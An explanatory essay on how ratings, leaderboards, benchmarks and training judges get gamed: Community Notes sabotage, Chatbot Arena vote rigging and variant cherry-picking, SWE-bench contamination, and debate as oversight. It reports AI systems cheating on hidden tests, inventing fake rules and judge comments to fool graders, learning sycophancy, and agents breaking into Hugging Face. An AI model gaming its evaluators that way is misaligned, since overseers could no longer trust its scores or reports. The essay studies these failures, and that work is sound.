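Community Notes, a system on the social network X, uses a much larger panel. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. Choosing notes by simple majority would work badly, because people who share a political outlook also tend to share mistakes. When a note embarrasses one party, ten thousand supporters of the other may judge it little better than a single juror would.

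X therefore looks for notes that people rate as helpful even though they usually disagree with one another. Its published formula predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. In simplified form, it is

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The program infers raters' viewpoints and notes' slants from the ratings alone, by finding the values that best predict those ratings. If the same people keep approving one group of notes and rejecting another, the program assigns them similar viewpoints. The last term then accounts for the approval a note gets because it suits a rater's side, and the note's helpfulness score reflects the remaining approval. X generally shows a note once this score reaches about 0.40.

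Suppose 100 raters lean left, with a viewpoint of +1, and 100 lean right, with a viewpoint of −1. They are all equally generous, and the baseline is 0.40. The helpfulness score is then the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.40.

| Note | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Helpfulness score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90% | 10% | 0.10 | No |
| Note that both sides like | 85% | 85% | 0.45 | Yes |
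| The same note after 14 hostile accounts join the right | 85% | 75% | just under 0.40 | No |
| Partisan note after 200 friendly accounts join the right | 90% | 70% | 0.40 | Yes |

If another 1,000 left-leaning raters arrive and 90% of them approve of the partisan note, its score stays at 0.10. In an ordinary vote, the note would win by a large majority. To get the note shown, its supporters must win over people on the right or create accounts that pass for them. To make the accounts pass, they could use them to rate other notes as right-leaning users do, and then use them all to approve the target note.

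In the example, getting the partisan note shown takes 200 accounts, but 14 accounts on one side are enough to hide a note that 85% of genuine raters on both sides find helpful. A rule that requires agreement between two groups gives a small part of either group something close to a veto. The exact numbers depend on my simplified assumptions about the raters, and X has other defences, such as giving less influence to people whose past ratings often differed from the final result. That makes sabotage harder, but it also gives raters a reason to predict what others will say, as UMA's penalty does.

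The formula measures agreement across viewpoints, not accuracy. It works well against errors that appeal to only one side. But if a false note cites a respectable-looking source that both sides trust, both may approve it, as in the jury that relied on a planted document. A true note may also never appear if one side refuses to accept it.

### Notes written by AI

In 2025 X began letting AI programs write Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) describes a plan in which people and language models both write notes, but only people rate them, and their ratings are used to train the models. The paper also warns that a model could learn to write notes that seem helpful rather than notes that are accurate. If raters sometimes find misleading notes helpful, a polished, well-sourced but misleading note may be more likely to be approved than a clumsy but accurate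 one.

Human writers have the same incentive, but a program can test and revise far more notes. Suppose an AI writer submits 1,000 notes, of which 900 are accurate. Raters approve 15% of the accurate notes and 5% of the inaccurate ones, so X shows 140 notes, 96% of them accurate. Training on the ratings then makes the writer more convincing, and approval rises to 30% for accurate notes and 20% for inaccurate ones. X now shows 290 notes, 93% of them accurate. By the platform's own measure, the writer is more than twice as successful, but readers now see 20 inaccurate notes instead of 5.

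*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a language model as a note writer on X. Raters found 13.07% of its notes helpful enough to be shown, compared with 18.02% of notes by people. The average helpfulness scores were 0.24 and 0.25, both well below the usual threshold. The model still had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers. This is possible if a minority of people write a large share of the successful notes.

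The comparison may understate how good the model's notes were. AI writers tended to submit notes later, so their notes collected fewer ratings, and X's formula lowers the score of a note with few ratings. Even a fairer comparison would measure approval rather than accuracy, because the shares of notes shown and the helpfulness scores both depend on raters' judgments.

AI writers have quickly become important to Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites an Indicator report whose headline claims that eight AI bots now write half of X's notes. The paper finds that AI writing improves speed, uses ratings more efficiently, and increases the number of notes that X shows. It stresses that people still decide which notes appear, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

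Requiring agreement between raters from opposing sides is a safeguard as long as the raters can check what they read. But if eight programs write half the notes and rely on similar models, the same mistake can appear in many notes at once, and raters on both sides may lack the time to investigate it. X could pay fact-checkers to investigate a random sample of the notes it shows, and reward AI writers for accuracy as well as approval. Users who distrust professional fact-checkers would probably object, and their distrust is one reason X asks for agreement between opposing sides.

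## AI benchmarks and leaderboards

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, such as 500 programming problems that a program grades. The score stands in for how well a system will do the work its users bring to it, which nobody can test in full. A leaderboard ranks systems by their scores, or by the votes of people who have compared their answers.

A high rank is valuable to developers because rankings affect which systems people use, how much publicity and funding developers get, and ultimately their revenue (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, *Leaderboard Hacking*, 2026).

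### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard based on votes, began in 2023 as an academic project and now belongs to a company called Arena. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed AI systems, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the systems' names.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If system A has the rating R_A and system B has the rating R_B, the model puts the chance that a voter prefers A at

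1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A 100-point lead in rating means winning 64% of votes. A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. These ratings can be used to compare two systems even if voters never compared them directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A's rating is 200 points above C's, which predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time.

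Arena ratings measure which answers visitors prefer to the questions they choose to ask. Many visitors are software developers who like puzzles. One set of 33,000 Arena conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer.

### The best of 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from two million of these contests and found that Arena let developers test several unreleased versions of a system under code names and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 variants on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google had ten in the first three months of that year, and academic laboratories had none. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, whose systems also compete on the leaderboard.

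As with multiple entries in a forecasting contest, the highest-scoring of several equally good variants will usually have been lucky. If errors are normally distributed, the top variant out of 27 will score on average 2.0 standard errors above its true level. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 11 points. The last column of the table assumes Arena collects another 2,000 votes after release and pools them with the first 1,000.

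| Equally good variants tested | Expected luck of the best, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes | After 2,000 further votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 8 |

A system that leads another by 22 points wins only 53% of the votes between them, but that lead can move it up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere system, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other systems ranked between them.

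Arena replied that the margins of error of these two scores overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. Arena estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain fades as new votes arrive. The method behind the table gives about 14 points for the same case, so the two estimates of the effect of luck are close.

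The larger disagreement is about a simulation of how much a developer gains by testing several variants of a model. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing ten variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. For ten variants to add 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is far more than the measurement error in Cohere's test, so voters would have to like some variants more than others. Arena argues that any large gain must then come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

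Arena has a point. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is 11 points. The best of 27 will score about 46 points above the average variant, and about 35 of those points will reflect a real difference in rating. But the comparison with other developers is still unfair if they tested only one variant. Willison also objects that hiding the losing scores rewards cherry-picking and deprives the public of useful information about how well each company is doing.

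Singh and colleagues also found that some developers got far more data than others. A developer that runs its own system can record every request that visitors send to it. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 systems with downloadable weights together received about 30%. Fully open-source systems received another 9%. Arena says it shows the best systems more often to give visitors a better experience. Old requests are useful for preparing a system because some are repeated. About 7% of December 2024 requests reappeared word for word in January.

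### The Llama 4 dispute and the rules in 2026

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they found it worse than some systems ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests, added the public version to the site and promised to change its rules.

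Making a chatbot more pleasant to talk to is a real improvement for people who want a pleasant chatbot. Entering a different version on a leaderboard from the one people can use doesn't help them, because the rating is for a version they can't get.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, requires a developer that wants a score on the day of an early release to confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. Arena removes the system if they differ. If a developer tested a system anonymously before releasing it, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The label warns readers that the score may be high by luck, but if any old votes stay in the calculation, some of that luck still affects the score.

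Developers may still test several variants and withdraw the ones that do badly. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena's rules set no numerical limit and refer only to the system's constraints. Arena also has a financial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks, since it supports itself by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, according to its *FAQ*.

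### Rigging the votes

A developer could also try to manipulate the rankings by sending in voters. The simplest method is for these voters to recognise the developer's system by its style and always vote for it. But Chatbot Arena has so many systems that any one appears in only about 1% of contests. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that gaining a single place this way takes more than 10,000 votes.

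A much more efficient method of rigging votes uses the links between ratings. If systems A and B have similar ratings, a false vote for a weak system over B lowers B's rating and can put A ahead, even though A wasn't in the contest. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a system's rank.

Fleisig and colleagues tested a simple form of vote rigging on a smaller set of 100,000 votes. The rigger votes for the favoured system when it appears and for the worse system when it doesn't. With up to 10,000 rigged votes, systems rose by as many as 15 places, and gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000. The rigger has to recognise the systems first, which wasn't very hard. The researchers identified systems with downloadable weights with over 80% precision and others about 40% to 50% of the time.

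They also found two attacks that need no false votes. In one, the manipulator writes requests in a language that the favoured system handles unusually well, then votes honestly. In the other, the manipulator adds copies of a system that the favoured one beats more easily than its rivals do. Suppose systems A and B split their contests evenly. A beats C 80% of the time and D 60% of the time, while B beats C 60% of the time and D 80% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, A and B are tied. After someone adds ten copies of C, A wins 76% of its contests and B only 61%, although neither has changed. In the data, adding ten copies of a well-chosen system moved one entrant from 19th place to fourth.

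Both studies simulated attacks on past votes, so they show what a developer could do, not that any developer has done it. Arena looks for bots and unusual voting patterns, and discards votes if an answer reveals the system's name. Rigging would also take more votes on a site with more traffic, since 10,000 votes made up about a tenth of the smaller dataset.

### Coding tests with three kinds of fault

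Coding benchmarks rely on tests rather than anyone's taste. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public software projects. An AI system reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version of SWE-bench in 2024 after engineers screened the problems for errors, and it became a standard measure of coding ability.

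In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed to solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests demanded details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

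That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve these without inside knowledge and all the others were sound, the best honest score would be about 84%. The leading systems had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI also found contamination, where a system's training data includes the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for, but the model's reasoning included information about the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question systems from OpenAI and two other companies about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one solution when given little more than the problem's identification number.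 The audit doesn't show how many points contamination added to any system's score.

Faulty tests would exist even if nobody cared about the results. They can lower scores by rejecting good work or raise them by accepting bad work. Contamination raises scores but may be accidental, because developers have good reasons to train their systems on public code, which includes the solutions. It becomes gaming if a developer trains on the answers to get a higher score, which OpenAI doesn't accuse anyone of doing. Correcting the tests would not remove contamination, and if the problems were replaced, a developer could still look for the new answers.

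Until July, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro are broken. AI agents supervised by researchers identified 200 faulty problems, and human engineers identified 249. Both groups found overly strict tests, misleading or incomplete descriptions, and tests so weak that an unfinished solution could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

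Checking benchmarks has become easier because AI agents can now run the tests and inspect failed attempts. OpenAI relies on benchmark scores to track progress and to help decide whether a model is safe to release. A test that rejects good solutions could make a model look less capable than it is.

### One AI system with three scores

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a problem with a system gaming its evaluation. METR gives a system software tasks of different lengths and estimates its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the system runs.

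OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Training that rewards a system for passing tests can encourage this kind of cheating. METR (2026) reports three estimates, depending on how it counts the cheating attempts.

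| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Any way of scoring attempts in which a system cheated can distort the estimate of its ability. Counting them all as failures may understate that ability, because the system might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for finding a flaw in the test. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

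Small changes in the success rate can have a large effect on the time horizon. Suppose a system attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. If the success rate falls by 10 percentage points whenever the task length doubles, and cheating has the same effect at every length, the highest estimate of the time horizon will be 16 times the lowest.

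METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The two lower estimates depend on METR having caught the cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as an honest success. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading systems, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

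### Private tests, random tasks and retirement

The obvious defence against contamination is to keep the test secret. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty tests. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified could do so because they had access to the problems and the tests. A test also doesn't stay secret for long if the evaluator sends its questions to a system on the developer's own servers, where the developer can record them.

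*Strategic Evaluation: Incentivizing AI Capability Coverage with Private Benchmarks* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if no questions leak, a developer who knows that a benchmark covers only mathematics and English has little reason to work on law or Amharic. The paper suggests drawing tasks at random from a hidden list. The developer then does best by preparing for everything that might be on the list, which can include abilities that the evaluator has no test for. Samantha's random selection of papers works in a similar way.

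Drawing more tasks in each round makes the average score more precise, but it also lets the developer learn the evaluator's habits much faster. Suppose there are 400 relevant tasks, and a system's scores on them have a standard deviation of 20 points. An average over four tasks has a standard error of about 10 points, which is too noisy for a useful ranking. With 32 tasks, the error falls to about 3.5 points. In the paper's model, the upper limit on society's loss from a developer's specialising in the test reaches 20% of its maximum after 25 rounds of four tasks, and 67% after 25 rounds of 32.

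Evaluators can counter this by finding gaps in their list and adding new tasks. The faster they do so, the more tasks they can safely reveal. But according to the paper, many benchmarks publish everything and are rarely updated. One well-known collection, HELM, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. These results come from theory and simulations, however. The model also assumes that developers improve at the tasks they prepare for, and a random draw won't stop a system from breaking into the grading program instead.

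Limiting submissions would reduce the effect of luck on scores. If a developer could test only three equally good variants, luck would add an expected 9 points to the best one's score, instead of 22. But a limit would also give developers less early feedback, and a company might get around it by entering variants through a partner. Rating a released system only on votes cast after its release would remove the luck from earlier rounds without restricting tests, though Arena would have to wait longer for a reliable score.

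Retiring a damaged test prevents further misuse but makes progress harder to track, because 60% on a new benchmark can't be compared with 80% on an old one. Retiring systems from a leaderboard can also distort the rankings of those that remain. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 systems, mostly without announcing it. In their simulation, removing one of four systems while visitors' requests were changing altered the ranking of the others. Arena now keeps a public list of the systems it has retired.

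### When the ability is real

Aiming at a benchmark can be a good way to build a useful system. If a coding test is varied and its checks are sound, learning to program may be the easiest way to pass it. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose 57 percentage points in eight months, from 23.3% to 80.3%. Engineers considered 249 of the problems broken, but even if every one of those had gone from failed to passed, 23 points of the gain would have come from other problems. Some of that could be contamination or cheating, but it would be rash to assume that all of it was.

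The best way to check whether a system's success on a test carries over to new tasks of the same kind is to try it on tasks written after its training ended. If it scores 80% on the old test and 60% on the new one, the new tasks may simply be harder, so testers should also try an older system that could not have seen either set. If the older system scores 50% on both, the tests are probably about equally hard, and some of the newer system's success on the old test doesn't carry over. If the older system falls from 50% to 30%, harder tasks explain the newer system's drop.

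It also helps to test a related ability that the developer wasn't aiming at. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests, their win rates against a Meta model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

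Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena. But practice in answering chat requests probably wouldn't teach a model much history or chemistry, so the flat scores don't show that the improvement was fake. Arena also objects that an AI judge, not human voters, chose the winners on ArenaHard. A better test would be to have people who don't use Chatbot Arena submit requests from their own work and compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

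Testing a system on new tasks doesn't expose cheating if the system cheats on those tasks too. To catch it, testers have to examine how the system reached its answers, and someone has to decide beforehand which shortcuts are against the rules.

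## AI systems trained to win a judge's approval

Developers usually calculate a benchmark score after building an AI system. When they use a judge's score during training, the training program changes the system in whatever way raises that score. They train systems this way for tasks such as giving advice or summarising a report, where no program can check the answer.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would pick, as with Chatbot Arena's ratings. On the usual scale, an answer with a one-point lead is predicted to win 73% of comparisons. The language model then answers new questions, the reward model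 scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers repeat this cycle many times, which would be far too expensive if people had to rate every answer.

If raters slightly prefer answers that sound certain, the reward model learns this preference along with their preference for correct answers. Answers written in a confident tone then score slightly higher, and the training program makes that tone more likely. This can happen even if the language model has no intention to deceive and no representation of the raters, because the program reinforces high-scoring behavior whatever the reason for the score.

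### How the true score rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this process continues. Enough human ratings would have cost too much to collect, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and compared the scores from the large and smaller models along the way.

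They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. In both cases, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original system. If the new system gives an answer with probability p and the original gave it with probability p₀, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p/p₀) over the new system's answers. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true score R was close to

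R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The original system's score counts as zero. In the first formula, α is how fast the true score rises at the start, and β determines how much the reward model's errors lower it later. Both vary with the reward model and the method.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the first formula applies directly. The table uses invented values, with α = 1 for both reward models, and β = 0.25 for the better one and 0.4 for the worse.

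| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True score, better reward model | True score, worse reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −0.84 |

The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Using the worse reward model to choose the best of 60,000 answers gives a worse result than taking the first answer. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

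At first, the reward model is selecting among ordinary answers, and the ones it scores highest are better. As the selection gets stricter, more of the winners are answers that it overrates, and the true score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors were independent noise with a bell-curve distribution, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected true score, though the improvement would be smaller than the proxy suggests. Such noise alone therefore can't explain the fall, which means that optimisation has reached unusual answers for which the reward model is systematically wrong, as in the extremal mechanism that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

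Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at nearly the same distance from the original model. Penalising the language model for moving away from the original worked about as well as stopping earlier.

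The "truth" in this experiment was a reward model, and the systems were versions of GPT-3. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far developers should optimise with a given number of human comparisons. In practice, developers can't tell from the scores when to stop, because they see only the proxy score, which keeps rising after the true score peaks.

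### Wrong answers that people find more convincing

A reward model can give high scores to answers that a person would reject at once. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training also makes answers more likely to fool people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

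The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

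| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward model, the judges did worse than chance. The trained systems invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passage, and wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the judges' tests without being correct.

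The programming result is the least surprising, since a program that handled only easy cases got full reward. The result with Chatbot Arena votes is harder to dismiss, because nobody designed those votes to reward misleading arguments. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, though, too long for most people to read in three minutes. The experiment is therefore evidence about hurried judges and small language models. Paid raters are often hurried too, but Wen and colleagues don't show that a patient expert would have been fooled as often.

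### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. Suppose a user says that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, and the original system agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. Raters who compare the two replies choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. In the standard mathematical treatment, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^λ, where λ is how strongly the training favours a high score over staying close to the original system. With the raters' preference fixed at 55%, the system agrees 41% of the time at λ = 5, 65% at λ = 10 and 93% at λ = 20.

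If raters chose the agreeable reply only 45% of the time, the same training at λ = 10 would cut agreement to 3%. Whether training increases or reduces agreement therefore depends on the raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy increases if agreeable replies are overrepresented among the original system's high-scoring replies. It traces this overrepresentation to a specific bias in how people compare replies.

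*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences, including one from Chatbot Arena. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. The paper concludes that the pressure to agree is local and varies with the topic, how valid the user's claim is, and the instructions to raters. It also cites work by Cheng and colleagues which found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships. The bias towards agreement is mostly small, but the goldfish example shows why a small bias may still matter after heavy optimisation.

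A system that agrees with a user who is right isn't being sycophantic. To distinguish sycophancy from correct agreement, testers can ask the same question several times, vary the opinion the user expresses, and see whether the answer changes with it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends this, along with measuring agreement and correctness separately.

### Language models as judges in training

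Many developers now use a language model as the judge, as some reviewers of papers do. A model costs less than a person and can follow written instructions about what to reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested such judges by repeating the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with newer systems. The open model gpt-oss-120b supplied the "true" scores from 0 to 9, and smaller models trained to imitate it served as the judges. Some judges gave a score at once, and others reasoned in writing first.

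AI systems trained against judges that didn't reason soon received nearly full marks from those judges, while the systems' true scores fell. This is reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Using a larger judge delayed the reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

Systems trained against the reasoning judges seemed to do much better, since their "true" scores rose too. But their answers had fooled both the judge and the source of those scores. One system, asked for an essay about habits that make people successful, refused and claimed that the platform's rules forbade essays. It added a marker suggesting that its reply had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. All 100 examples that the researchers inspected used this strategy, and it still worked after they rewrote the instructions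 to warn against it.

The trick also worked on judges not used in training. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative writing section of a newer version of ArenaHard, this small system scored 89.6%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5.

Testing a judge on ordinary answers gives little warning of such failures. A judge that scored without reasoning, but had a checklist for each question, reached 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and a reasoning judge reached 89.3. Yet gpt-oss-120b's scores fell for systems trained against the first judge and rose for those trained against the second, though only because those systems learned to fool gpt-oss-120b. The test answers came from systems that had not been trained against either judge, so the test missed the kinds of answers that such training later produced.

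METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a July evaluation seemed mainly interested in how their scorer worked.

### Why a lie might lose a debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, with one winning whatever the other loses. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so that each system would do best by telling the truth, even about questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

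Suppose a company has 1,024 invoices, and one debater overstates their total by $50,000. The judge has time to check only one invoice. The opponent asks for the subtotal of each half. If the two subtotals add up to the false total, at least one of them is false, and the opponent picks that one and asks for the subtotals of its halves. After ten rounds they reach a single invoice, which the judge checks. A debater who gave the true total could answer every question truthfully and pass the judge's check.

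*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains a result from complexity theory that came with the debate proposal. A judge limited to quick calculations can solve problems in the class P. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate whose length grows moderately with the size of the question. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time. The result assumes that the debaters can find the best moves. The paper argues that research should focus on learning, since real systems have to acquire such abilities through training.

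The main objection to debate is that a debater may know the opponent's argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no remedy.

With invoices, the opponent can add up each half and see which subtotal is wrong. But suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and checking any step is as hard as the original question. An opponent who has to guess which step to challenge will pick the false one only 1% of the time. Saying that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

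*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the opponent estimate the probability that each step is right, so nobody has to find the false one. If each of 100 independent steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 37%, which is a good reason not to rely on the conclusion. This answers the objection in theory, under assumptions about how well the debaters can calculate and estimate.

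### Early experiments with debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first experiments on debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not make human judges more accurate. Later studies let the debaters see a text that the judge couldn't, and debate then did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Without such an information gap, debate didn't reliably do better than letting the judge answer alone.

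Most of those studies used debaters that had not been trained to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained its debaters by having a system debate itself, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain. This is some evidence that the benefit comes from having an opponent rather than from better arguments alone.

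In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic helped the judge on coding and logic tasks only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made little difference.

### Training a solver and a critic together

The strongest evidence for debate so far comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary set-up, the system wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate set-up, the same system also played a critic,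 which argued against the solution and received the remaining share of the votes as its reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge accepted more and more wrong answers. With a critic, the judge's reliability stayed roughly steady for much longer.

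| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the automatic check. The gain was only two points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. That stability matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

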